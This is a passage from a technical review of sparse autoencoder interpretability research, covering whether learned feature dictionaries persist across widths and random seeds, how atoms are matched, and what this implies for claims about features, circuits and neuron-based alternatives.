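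Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings, raising k from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

They first matched the atoms of each SAE one to one with those of every larger SAE, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An atom is persistent if it has a match at every larger width. The last column below shows how many atoms had a match in an SAE of the same width trained with a different random seed.

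| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Persistence was about 70% at a width of 4,096 latents and lower at the other two widths. At 32,768, changing the width reduced the number of matches only slightly more than changing the seed did, although those latents had to match just two larger SAEs. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

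They then trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across mixtures. At most 15% of principal components matched, and usually almost none did. Chance can't explain the SAE matches, since a cosine of 0.7 between random directions in 3,072 dimensions is about 39 standard deviations from zero. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular and don't use sparsity.

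For hierarchies, they looked for the single latent that best identified each known category, such as a word's first letter, a city's country or an animal's family. Average accuracy on held-out examples was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of each hierarchy. Wider SAEs also have more latents to choose from, which would raise accuracy even if the latents weren't true features.

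The latent for words that start with "a" was the clearest case of a returning parent. The table shows the share of words in each of four groups that activated this latent in the Gemini SAEs.

| Latents | k | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and their atoms contained part of the "a" direction. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues trained the smaller SAEs with k = 128. The parent was lost mainly because k was too low, so widening an SAE without raising k may not recover it.

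### How far the two bodies of evidence conflict

The recovery principle predicts that larger SAEs add rarer features, and the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found fit this prediction. But Leask and colleagues also found latents that are mixtures in large SAEs, whereas Peng and colleagues expect them mainly in small ones.

The choice of k could explain much of this difference. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs averaged between 35 and 44 active latents even as their width grew 128-fold. According to Peng and colleagues, such a low k forces large SAEs to learn mixtures. The type of loss matters too, because an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty has no nested pairs like "dog" and "labrador" at any width. Repeating the stitching and meta-SAE experiments with k rising alongside width would directly test the effect of k, but nobody has done this.

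The two groups also studied different kinds of vectors. An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas the GPT-2 and Gemma activations are taken at each token, partway through the model's computation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Its authors expected "yellow shovel" to activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Wide SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data with 70 known features, but in a small Gemma model, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's latents. This isn't necessarily a failure of the SAE, since the network itself may change how it represents the noun.

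A cosine threshold of 0.7 is too loose to distinguish atoms from mixtures. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them, so "pet + cat" in one SAE would count as a match for "pet" in another. The hedged atom in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.97 with a₁ and would pass a much stricter test. Requiring each match to be the only candidate doesn't address this problem, and it barely changed the results (25% to 57% across text mixtures).

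Persistence among 70% of atoms is also weak evidence about the other 30%. They could be mixtures that later separate, as the theory allows, or arbitrary choices among dictionaries that fit about equally well. In simulations that satisfied the postulate, with the right k and no hierarchy, 94% to 96% of latents persisted, as measured by their activations at a threshold of 0.8. In the real SAEs with 4,096 latents, 60% and 66% persisted at the easier threshold of 0.7. Wrong values of k, hierarchies or imperfect training could explain the gap, but so could a failure of the postulate.

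The evidence is weakest for the largest SAE because there is no larger one to compare it with. The persistent Gemini atoms from the SAE with 4,096 latents match about 2% of the largest SAE's 131,072 atoms, and those from the SAE with 32,768 latents match about 12%. Even if every atom in the SAE with 65,536 latents had a match, half of the largest dictionary would remain unmatched. Most of the unmatched atoms probably represent rare features, for which the recovery principle gives the weakest guarantees.

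## How much of the dictionary returns when training is repeated

SAEs of different widths may learn different dictionaries because of their widths or because of chance. Training the same SAE twice, changing only the random seed, shows how much of the difference is due to chance. It also tests uniqueness without requiring knowledge of the true features. If only one dictionary minimises the loss, up to order and scale, and training finds it, both runs must return that dictionary.

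Disagreement between runs also limits how accurate the atoms can be. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 37° apart, so at least one of them is 18° or more from the true atom, whatever its direction.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because both runs can learn the same mixture of true atoms. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on 16 kinds of synthetic data. Agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms, and agreement measured on the codes correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. But the results ranged from almost complete failure to almost perfect recovery, so these correlations don't show that agreement between seeds can rank two SAEs of similar quality.

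### Matching the atoms

An SAE's atoms have no fixed order, so researchers have to pair up the atoms of two SAEs before comparing them. Suppose atom 1 of the first SAE has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with atoms A and B of the second, and atom 2 has cosines of 0.85 and 0.3. Both are closest to A. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine, which here matches atom 1 with B and atom 2 with A, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.2.

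The simpler alternative to one-to-one matching pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour is already paired with another atom. This takes much less time and memory. EleutherAI, a research organisation, reported that a one-to-one matching of 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. The two methods usually give similar results, but an SAE with many near-duplicate atoms can look more stable under the simpler one.

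Researchers then report either the mean cosine similarity of the pairs or the share of pairs above a threshold. The threshold is usually 0.7, which is low enough for some mixtures of features to count as matches.

Any score also needs a chance baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, uses the matched cosine of two random dictionaries of the same size. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the baseline for nearest neighbours from the largest inner product among random unit vectors. This baseline is about 0.15 for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions. It is higher in fewer dimensions, so "2.4 times chance" in a small model can be the same cosine as "five times chance" in a larger one.

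Random vectors are a weak baseline because real activations concentrate in certain directions, so even unrelated dictionaries fitted to them would overlap more than random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Few atoms returned from seed to seed, far fewer than with the trained GPT-2. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so seed stability detected a problem that interpretability scores missed.

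### Thirty per cent and 0.80

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents twice, once by encoder vectors and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. (An earlier EleutherAI post gave 53% for SAEs of that size on the same layer, so the figure is not very precise.)

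They then trained nine SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. So the chance of returning must vary between latents, with some returning nearly every time and others almost never.

The shared fraction fell with more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE can therefore miss interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

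Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They report a mean absolute cosine of about 0.80 between matched atoms for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

The mean cosine can be 0.80 even if most atoms fall below a strict threshold. If 30% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.69, the mean would be 0.77, but only 30% would pass the threshold. Requiring the encoders to match as well can lower the share much further. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of atoms had a close counterpart in another run, but only 1.7% of latents counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

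The choice of measure is not the whole explanation, however. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, the mean cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't, so the overall mean was below 0.72. Their SAEs also differed from Song and colleagues' in several ways:

| Study | Activations | Latents | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, output of one feedforward block | 131,000 | 30% shared |
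| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, output of one feedforward block | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, the running total of all blocks so far | 16,384 | Mean cosine 0.80 |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, the running total of all blocks so far | 16,384 | Under 2% shared, mean cosine at most 0.32 |

Song and colleagues also tried several training settings and kept the one with the highest agreement. Their 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve on a small model, whereas the 30% came from a much larger SAE on a larger model. Both figures can be correct, but neither applies to SAEs in general.

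### Width and frequency

Song and colleagues used synthetic data to study what lowers agreement. With 16 true atoms in eight dimensions, three features active per sample and the right width, TopK SAEs reached the mean cosine of 0.97 with the true atoms mentioned earlier. SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. They then changed the width:

| True atoms | Latents | Mean cosine with the true atoms | Mean cosine between seeds |
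|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the SAE had learned the true atoms well, but its 80 surplus latents lowered the agreement. If the other 80 latents agreed between seeds at 0.95, the surplus latents averaged only 0.59. So a low score on a real model doesn't show that every atom is unreliable. In the second row, each SAE had enough latents for only a tenth of the features, and both measures fell.

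Common features were more reproducible on real activations too. Song and colleagues grouped the matched latents on Pythia-160M by how often they fired:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This fits the principle of Peng and colleagues that an undersized SAE recovers the most common features. In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, the number of latents an SAE used for a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many latents. A shortage of examples could also contribute, since at these rates latents in the rarest group would have fired on only 50 to 1,200 of the 500 million training tokens.

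Latents that pointed in similar directions usually had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the two latents' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 on average for pairs with cosines above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs with cosines below 0.11.

### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching atom, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

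The unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them for a fair comparison. This removed more activations in total than switching off the stable latents, but did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Stable and unstable latents also differed in meaning. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, such as "tro" at the start of a word. "Substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

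Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable atoms are different choices of directions within a subspace that every run finds. In their SAEs, the directions that best summarised the unstable atoms of one run did almost as well for another run's. The unstable atoms also spread over fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. (Effective rank counts dimensions, giving less weight to those the atoms barely use.)

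The subspace still has about 450 to 500 dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace contains on average 59% of any vector's squared length, so considerable overlap between runs is guaranteed. The result makes a shared subspace plausible but doesn't identify a small set of variables.

Their synthetic test shows the effect more clearly. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in one plane. The other 80 returned in nearly every run and matched the true atoms, while the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time.

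A further test by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that the data contained much of the missing information about the atoms in the plane, which they call non-identifiable. They took samples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's atoms were. The procedure isn't practical because it relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane, but it shows that an SAE can fail to find atoms that its training data at least partly determine.

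How much of the dictionary returns also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
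| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gave the most repeatable atoms but the worst reconstruction. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80, and had a third as many unstable latents.

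Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia, with TopK SAEs ahead of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. They attribute much of the difference to the L1 SAEs' many rarely active latents, which lower a mean taken over all latents. Near-duplicate latents may also have helped the L1 SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison, which matched latents by nearest neighbour rather than one-to-one. Choi and colleagues found many duplicates in ReLU SAEs. For the main GPT-2 setting, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matched latents.

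The effect of width isn't consistent either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

### Longer training and more data

Reconstruction error stops improving long before the atoms stop changing. Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), but agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Their mean cosine similarity reached 0.73, compared with about 0.30 by chance. Repeated passes add no new data, so the improvement came from optimisation alone.

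On Pythia-410M, wide dictionaries at first seemed less stable than narrow ones. With enough training, stability ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for every width. Some of the reported effect of width may therefore come from stopping wide SAEs too early.

High agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents, the mean cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs without restarts. A common way to restart a latent is to point it at a badly reconstructed activation, so two runs may restart their latents in similar directions without having learned the same features.

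Longer training on new text also helps, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

In the October study by Ghosh and colleagues, more data also raised agreement with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The figures given earlier were for a BatchTopK SAE; for a ReLU SAE, the shared fraction rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, although few latents passed the threshold. Most latents therefore had a recognisable counterpart before their directions were close.

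This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of more data from that of more training. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At a fixed batch size, using each activation once means fewer steps with less data. In two of their three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, the shared fractions may be higher than different seeds would give.

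Shared starting weights can affect other comparisons too. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect this is why another group could match latents between layers so well.

### Training for agreement

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train SAEs whose latents have a fixed order. An ordered SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on, and common features are expected to come first. A Matryoshka SAE does this with only a few nested parts of its dictionary.

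They claim too much in stating that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the codes are nonnegative, every minimiser of this loss is the true dictionary, in order of frequency. Hedged atoms can lower the error of the shorter reconstructions. In the hedging example from the last section, the squared error with the true atoms is 0.05 using the first atom alone and zero using both. Tilting the first atom towards the second by 0.1 radians lowers the first error to 0.0425 and raises the second to at most 0.0025. The sum falls from 0.05 to at most 0.045, so the true atoms don't minimise the loss.

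Fixing the order can't raise a matched score by itself either, since the Hungarian algorithm ignores order. Any gain has to come from better atoms. In a synthetic test with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, there was a large gain:

| SAE | Mean cosine with the true atoms | Mean cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.479 | 0.572 |
| Ordered | 0.814 | 0.664 |

If two runs made unrelated errors, their cosine with each other would be roughly the square of their cosine with the true dictionary. For the ordered SAE, that square is 0.814², or 0.66, which is almost exactly the measured agreement. For the TopK SAE, the square is only 0.23, but its runs were closer to each other than to the true dictionary, so they must have shared many of the same errors.

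On Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents put matched atoms in similar positions, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8. Their early atoms were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their later atoms were less repeatable, and average repeatability over the whole dictionary was lower. Training also took more compute, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) instead requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one in the relaxed version, which limits the directions an atom can take. This made dictionaries for vision models more stable, and the relaxed version found separate atoms for a rabbit's ears, face and paws. But when Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

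The restriction can also exclude the true atoms. If "cat" never occurs alone and the features are nonnegative and linearly independent, every average of activations that contains the cat atom also contains part of some other atom. The strict version would then return a mixture instead of the cat atom, possibly the same mixture in every run.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, which raised the shared fraction of live latents on Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving around 1,700 out of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the fraction did, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents would have done about as well, but they didn't test one.

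### Why two runs disagree

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries because training stopped short of the best one, because several dictionaries are equally good under the chosen loss, or because the data leave some atoms undetermined under any reasonable limit on sparsity. Comparing the two dictionaries is not enough to identify the cause.

SAE training can fail to recover the dictionary even when the samples contain enough information to do so. Choi and colleagues generated a million samples in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active features each. TopK SAEs matched the true atoms with a mean cosine of 0.98 when there were 3,072 atoms, but only 0.18, barely above chance, when there were 12,288. Choi and colleagues' own method, which solves for each code separately, recovered almost all the atoms from the same kind of data.

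The same method was less successful on real activations. Across four vision and language models, its atoms had a mean cosine similarity of 0.84 between seeds, only 1.9% better than the best SAE on that measure. Its codes improved more, to a mean correlation of 0.78. Better inference alone evidently doesn't remove the disagreement between seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that different dictionaries can reconstruct the data almost equally well. They pooled the atoms of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that had recurred most often. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE but had far fewer unstable atoms. Because the reconstruction loss is nearly the same for both dictionaries, it does little to steer ordinary training toward the more repeatable one.

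Earlier sections gave the clearest examples of atoms that the data don't determine, such as a feature that never occurs without another. No one has measured what share of the unstable latents in real models are of this kind.

One experiment could separate the causes. Take a trained SAE and use its reconstructions, instead of the original activations, as the training data for new SAEs with different seeds. These vectors have a known dictionary and known k-sparse codes, but keep the combinations of latents that occur in real text. There are then three possible outcomes:

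| New SAEs | Likely cause of the original disagreement |
|---|---|
| Have a higher loss than the first SAE on the same vectors | Training stops short of the best dictionary |
| Have an equal or lower loss with different atoms | The loss or the data allow several dictionaries |
| Recover the first SAE's atoms | The part of the real activations that the first SAE didn't reconstruct |

The comparison should use the first SAE's own loss instead of zero, because a one-pass encoder generally can't recover the codes exactly. Solving for each code separately would avoid that problem.

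If the second outcome occurs, repeating the test with a smaller k or fewer latents would show whether the settings caused it. A tighter limit on active latents rules out alternatives that need extra ones, as it did in the synthetic tests of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It would not rule out the alternative atoms for "cat" and "animal", because they are just as sparse.

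## Which claims about features depend on uniqueness

When two dictionaries fit a network's activations equally well, a claim about a single direction can hold under both, but a claim about the whole set of features usually depends on which dictionary is used. To see the difference, suppose the cat and car atoms from the first section fit the data as well as the rival atoms "cat + car" and "cat − car", and have the same loss.

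### Detecting a concept

A researcher with the mixed dictionary might label the "cat + car" latent a cat detector. It fires on every text that mentions a cat, but also on every text that mentions a car. The researcher can verify both facts with labelled texts, and the error rates don't depend on whether anyone has trained another SAE. The stronger claim that this latent is the model's cat feature fails, because the other dictionary has a latent that detects cats without these false positives.

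*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares SAEs on a chosen task with a dictionary computed from labels for the relevant concepts. This comparison doesn't require the SAE's dictionary to be unique, but it covers only concepts that someone thought to label.

Also, when researchers search thousands of latents for a detector, some will match any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs to limit these false discoveries. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent that keeps its correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the label. Enkhbayar fits a classifier to the latents and their copies together. If a latent adds no information about the label beyond the other latents, its weight is as likely to be smaller than its copy's as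 larger. The number of latents with weights well below their copies' therefore estimates how many of those with weights well above their copies' got them by chance.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, the method selected 129 latents for predicting whether a review was positive. He concludes that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". That doesn't follow, because a good latent for French text would also fail this test. The guarantee on false discoveries also assumes that the synthetic copies used for comparison match the latents' distribution. His copies are Gaussian, which is a poor match for latents that are often exactly zero.

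The test also depends on the dictionary, because it measures whether a latent adds information to all the others. Suppose the label is whether a text mentions a cat, and the strengths of both features vary. With separate atoms, the cat latent is enough to determine the label, and the car latent adds nothing. With the mixed atoms, the strength of "cat" is the sum of the two latents, so both are needed. The number of "real" latents therefore rises from one to two, although the activations are the same.

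### Steering and switching off

Adding a vector to an activation has the same effect whichever dictionary the vector came from. If adding "cat + car" makes a model write about cats, that result holds, but the researcher's description of the vector may be wrong because the vector also adds "car".

Switching a latent off is different, because the amount removed depends on the code. The text that mentions both a cat and a car has activation (3.2, 1.6). Switching off the cat latent leaves (1.2, 1.6), the activation for a car alone. In the mixed dictionary the code is (2, 0), so switching off "cat + car" leaves (0, 0) and switching off "cat − car" changes nothing. A researcher using the mixed dictionary could conclude that the model's representation of the cat can't be removed without also removing its representation of the car.

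Successful steering is also weak evidence for any one dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the output vectors of single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Lists of features, and features that seem to be missing

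An inventory of a model's features depends entirely on the dictionary being unique. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, one dictionary contains six features and an equally exact one contains nine combinations, so even the number of features depends on which dictionary the researcher chooses.

Claims that a model lacks a feature also fail when the dictionary is not unique, and they matter more, because someone may want to say that a model has no feature for deception. A researcher with only the second of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, for example, could have wrongly concluded that the model had no feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations.

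A supervised probe is a better test of absence because it is trained to detect the concept directly from the activations. In the mixed dictionary, no latent stands for "cat", but a probe that adds the two latents recovers it exactly. If the probe also fails, that shows only that no linear readout of that layer detects the concept.

### Circuits and comparisons between models

A circuit describes which features in one layer drive which features in the next. Suppose a later feature copies the strength of "cat". With separate atoms, the circuit has one connection, from "cat". With the mixed atoms, it has two connections of equal weight, and switching off "cat + car" on a text about a cat halves the later feature. This causal effect is real, but which parts appear in the circuit depends on the dictionary.

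If we prefer the simplest diagram, we would pick the separate atoms here. On real models, simplicity may not decide between SAEs and other units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of a transformer's MLP layers (the feedforward blocks between its attention layers) are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they traced circuits directly on neurons.

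SAEs trained on two different models can differ because the models differ or because the SAE training runs do. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. If SAEs for the original model and a finetuned version shared 40%, almost all of the mismatch could come from the SAEs, and a latent found only in the finetuned model's SAE might have nothing to do with the finetuning. A comparison between models therefore needs the overlap between SAEs trained on the same model as its baseline. Comparing neurons avoids this problem for a finetuned model and its base, because the finetuned model inherits the base model's neurons. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron with its earlier version to look for hidden behaviours introduced by finetuning.

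### Why a unique answer can still be wrong

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard example of a decomposition whose uniqueness doesn't show that its components are real features. The components are perpendicular, and they are unique up to sign if the variances along them are all distinct.

Suppose the strengths of "cat" and "car" are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance matrix of the activations is then a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, where a₁ and a₂ are the two atoms. Multiplying it by a₁ + a₂ gives 1.6(a₁ + a₂), and multiplying it by a₁ − a₂ gives 0.4(a₁ − a₂), because the atoms have an inner product of 0.6. So the principal components point along "cat + car" and "cat − car", with variances 1.6 and 0.4. Every researcher with enough data would get these same two directions, but both are mixtures of the two features.

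PCA's solution is unique because it requires perpendicular directions, but the true atoms aren't perpendicular. Whatever uniqueness an SAE has comes from requiring sparse codes. Sparsity is a more plausible assumption about features, but repeatable results don't confirm it any more than they confirm PCA's assumption of perpendicular directions.

Readable results do not show that a dictionary has recovered the true features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. This suggests that directions can be easy to describe even when they mix several features.

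### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary can also describe the data instead of the network. If a sparse input Ax passes through a random matrix R, the result is (RA)x, which has the same code x, so Hillar and Sommer could recover edges from the codes of randomly compressed image patches. If RA and the codes meet the conditions of a uniqueness theorem, the dictionary is unique, but it still contains no information about anything the network learned.

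In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested SAEs on transformers with random weights. They found that common summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has picked up computation that the network learned. They suggest that text may already have superposed structure that a random network preserves, or that the random network may add such structure. They also say that some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, so the result is a criticism of the scores more than of every latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites this work in asking whether SAEs beat random baselines.

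Seed stability is a useful filter because it separated trained from random networks in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues. But a dictionary can be stable across seeds without reflecting anything the network learned, as the random matrix shows, so testing whether the network uses an atom still requires an intervention.

### The argument for neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this interpretation was mistaken. Cammarata works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks that a network's own neurons and circuits are its interpretable units, and that researchers can mostly study them without training a second model.

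Part of his case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but he finds that 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. He also reconsiders a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into dog neurons. He and a colleague had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later use, but he now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

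Many of the remaining odd neurons, he argues, developed through what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step was small, but the inputs look arbitrary to someone who sees the neuron only at the end of training. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how weak activations are counted and on what is considered one thing.

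*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up from November, studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, since knowing the topic is often enough. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

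Neurons have an advantage when it comes to uniqueness. An MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes what the layer computes. The layer still computes the same thing if the neurons are reordered, or if a neuron's input weights are scaled up and its output weights scaled down by the same factor. Neurons are therefore fixed up to order and scale, which is all that the dictionary theorems guarantee, and a researcher can read their values directly instead of inferring a code.

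Neurons are fixed, but that doesn't make them the right units, just as it doesn't for PCA components. Describing neurons also involves some choice. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe neurons by clustering the circuits behind their strong activations into "modes". Different clusterings could fit about equally well, so the number of modes for a given neuron may not be unique.

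### Replies to Goodfire

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns sparsity. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's model needs 12% of its active neurons when the count includes the subnetwork that every token passes through, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

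Those numbers are far larger than the numbers of active atoms in the sparse codes of earlier sections. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons in each. Their output vectors lie in 5,376 dimensions, where no overcomplete dictionary can guarantee that a code with more than 2,688 active atoms is unique. An SAE trained on one layer's output would therefore not be guaranteed to find the neurons, even if they were the right units.

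In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this kind of recovery on a small language model that they built to have sparse, interpretable neurons. An SAE is trained only on a layer's output, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output from the input. The transcoder's vectors had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity with the known neuron vectors than the SAE's did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further, describing many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", but it also cites standard evaluations in which learned features score as more interpretable than neurons.

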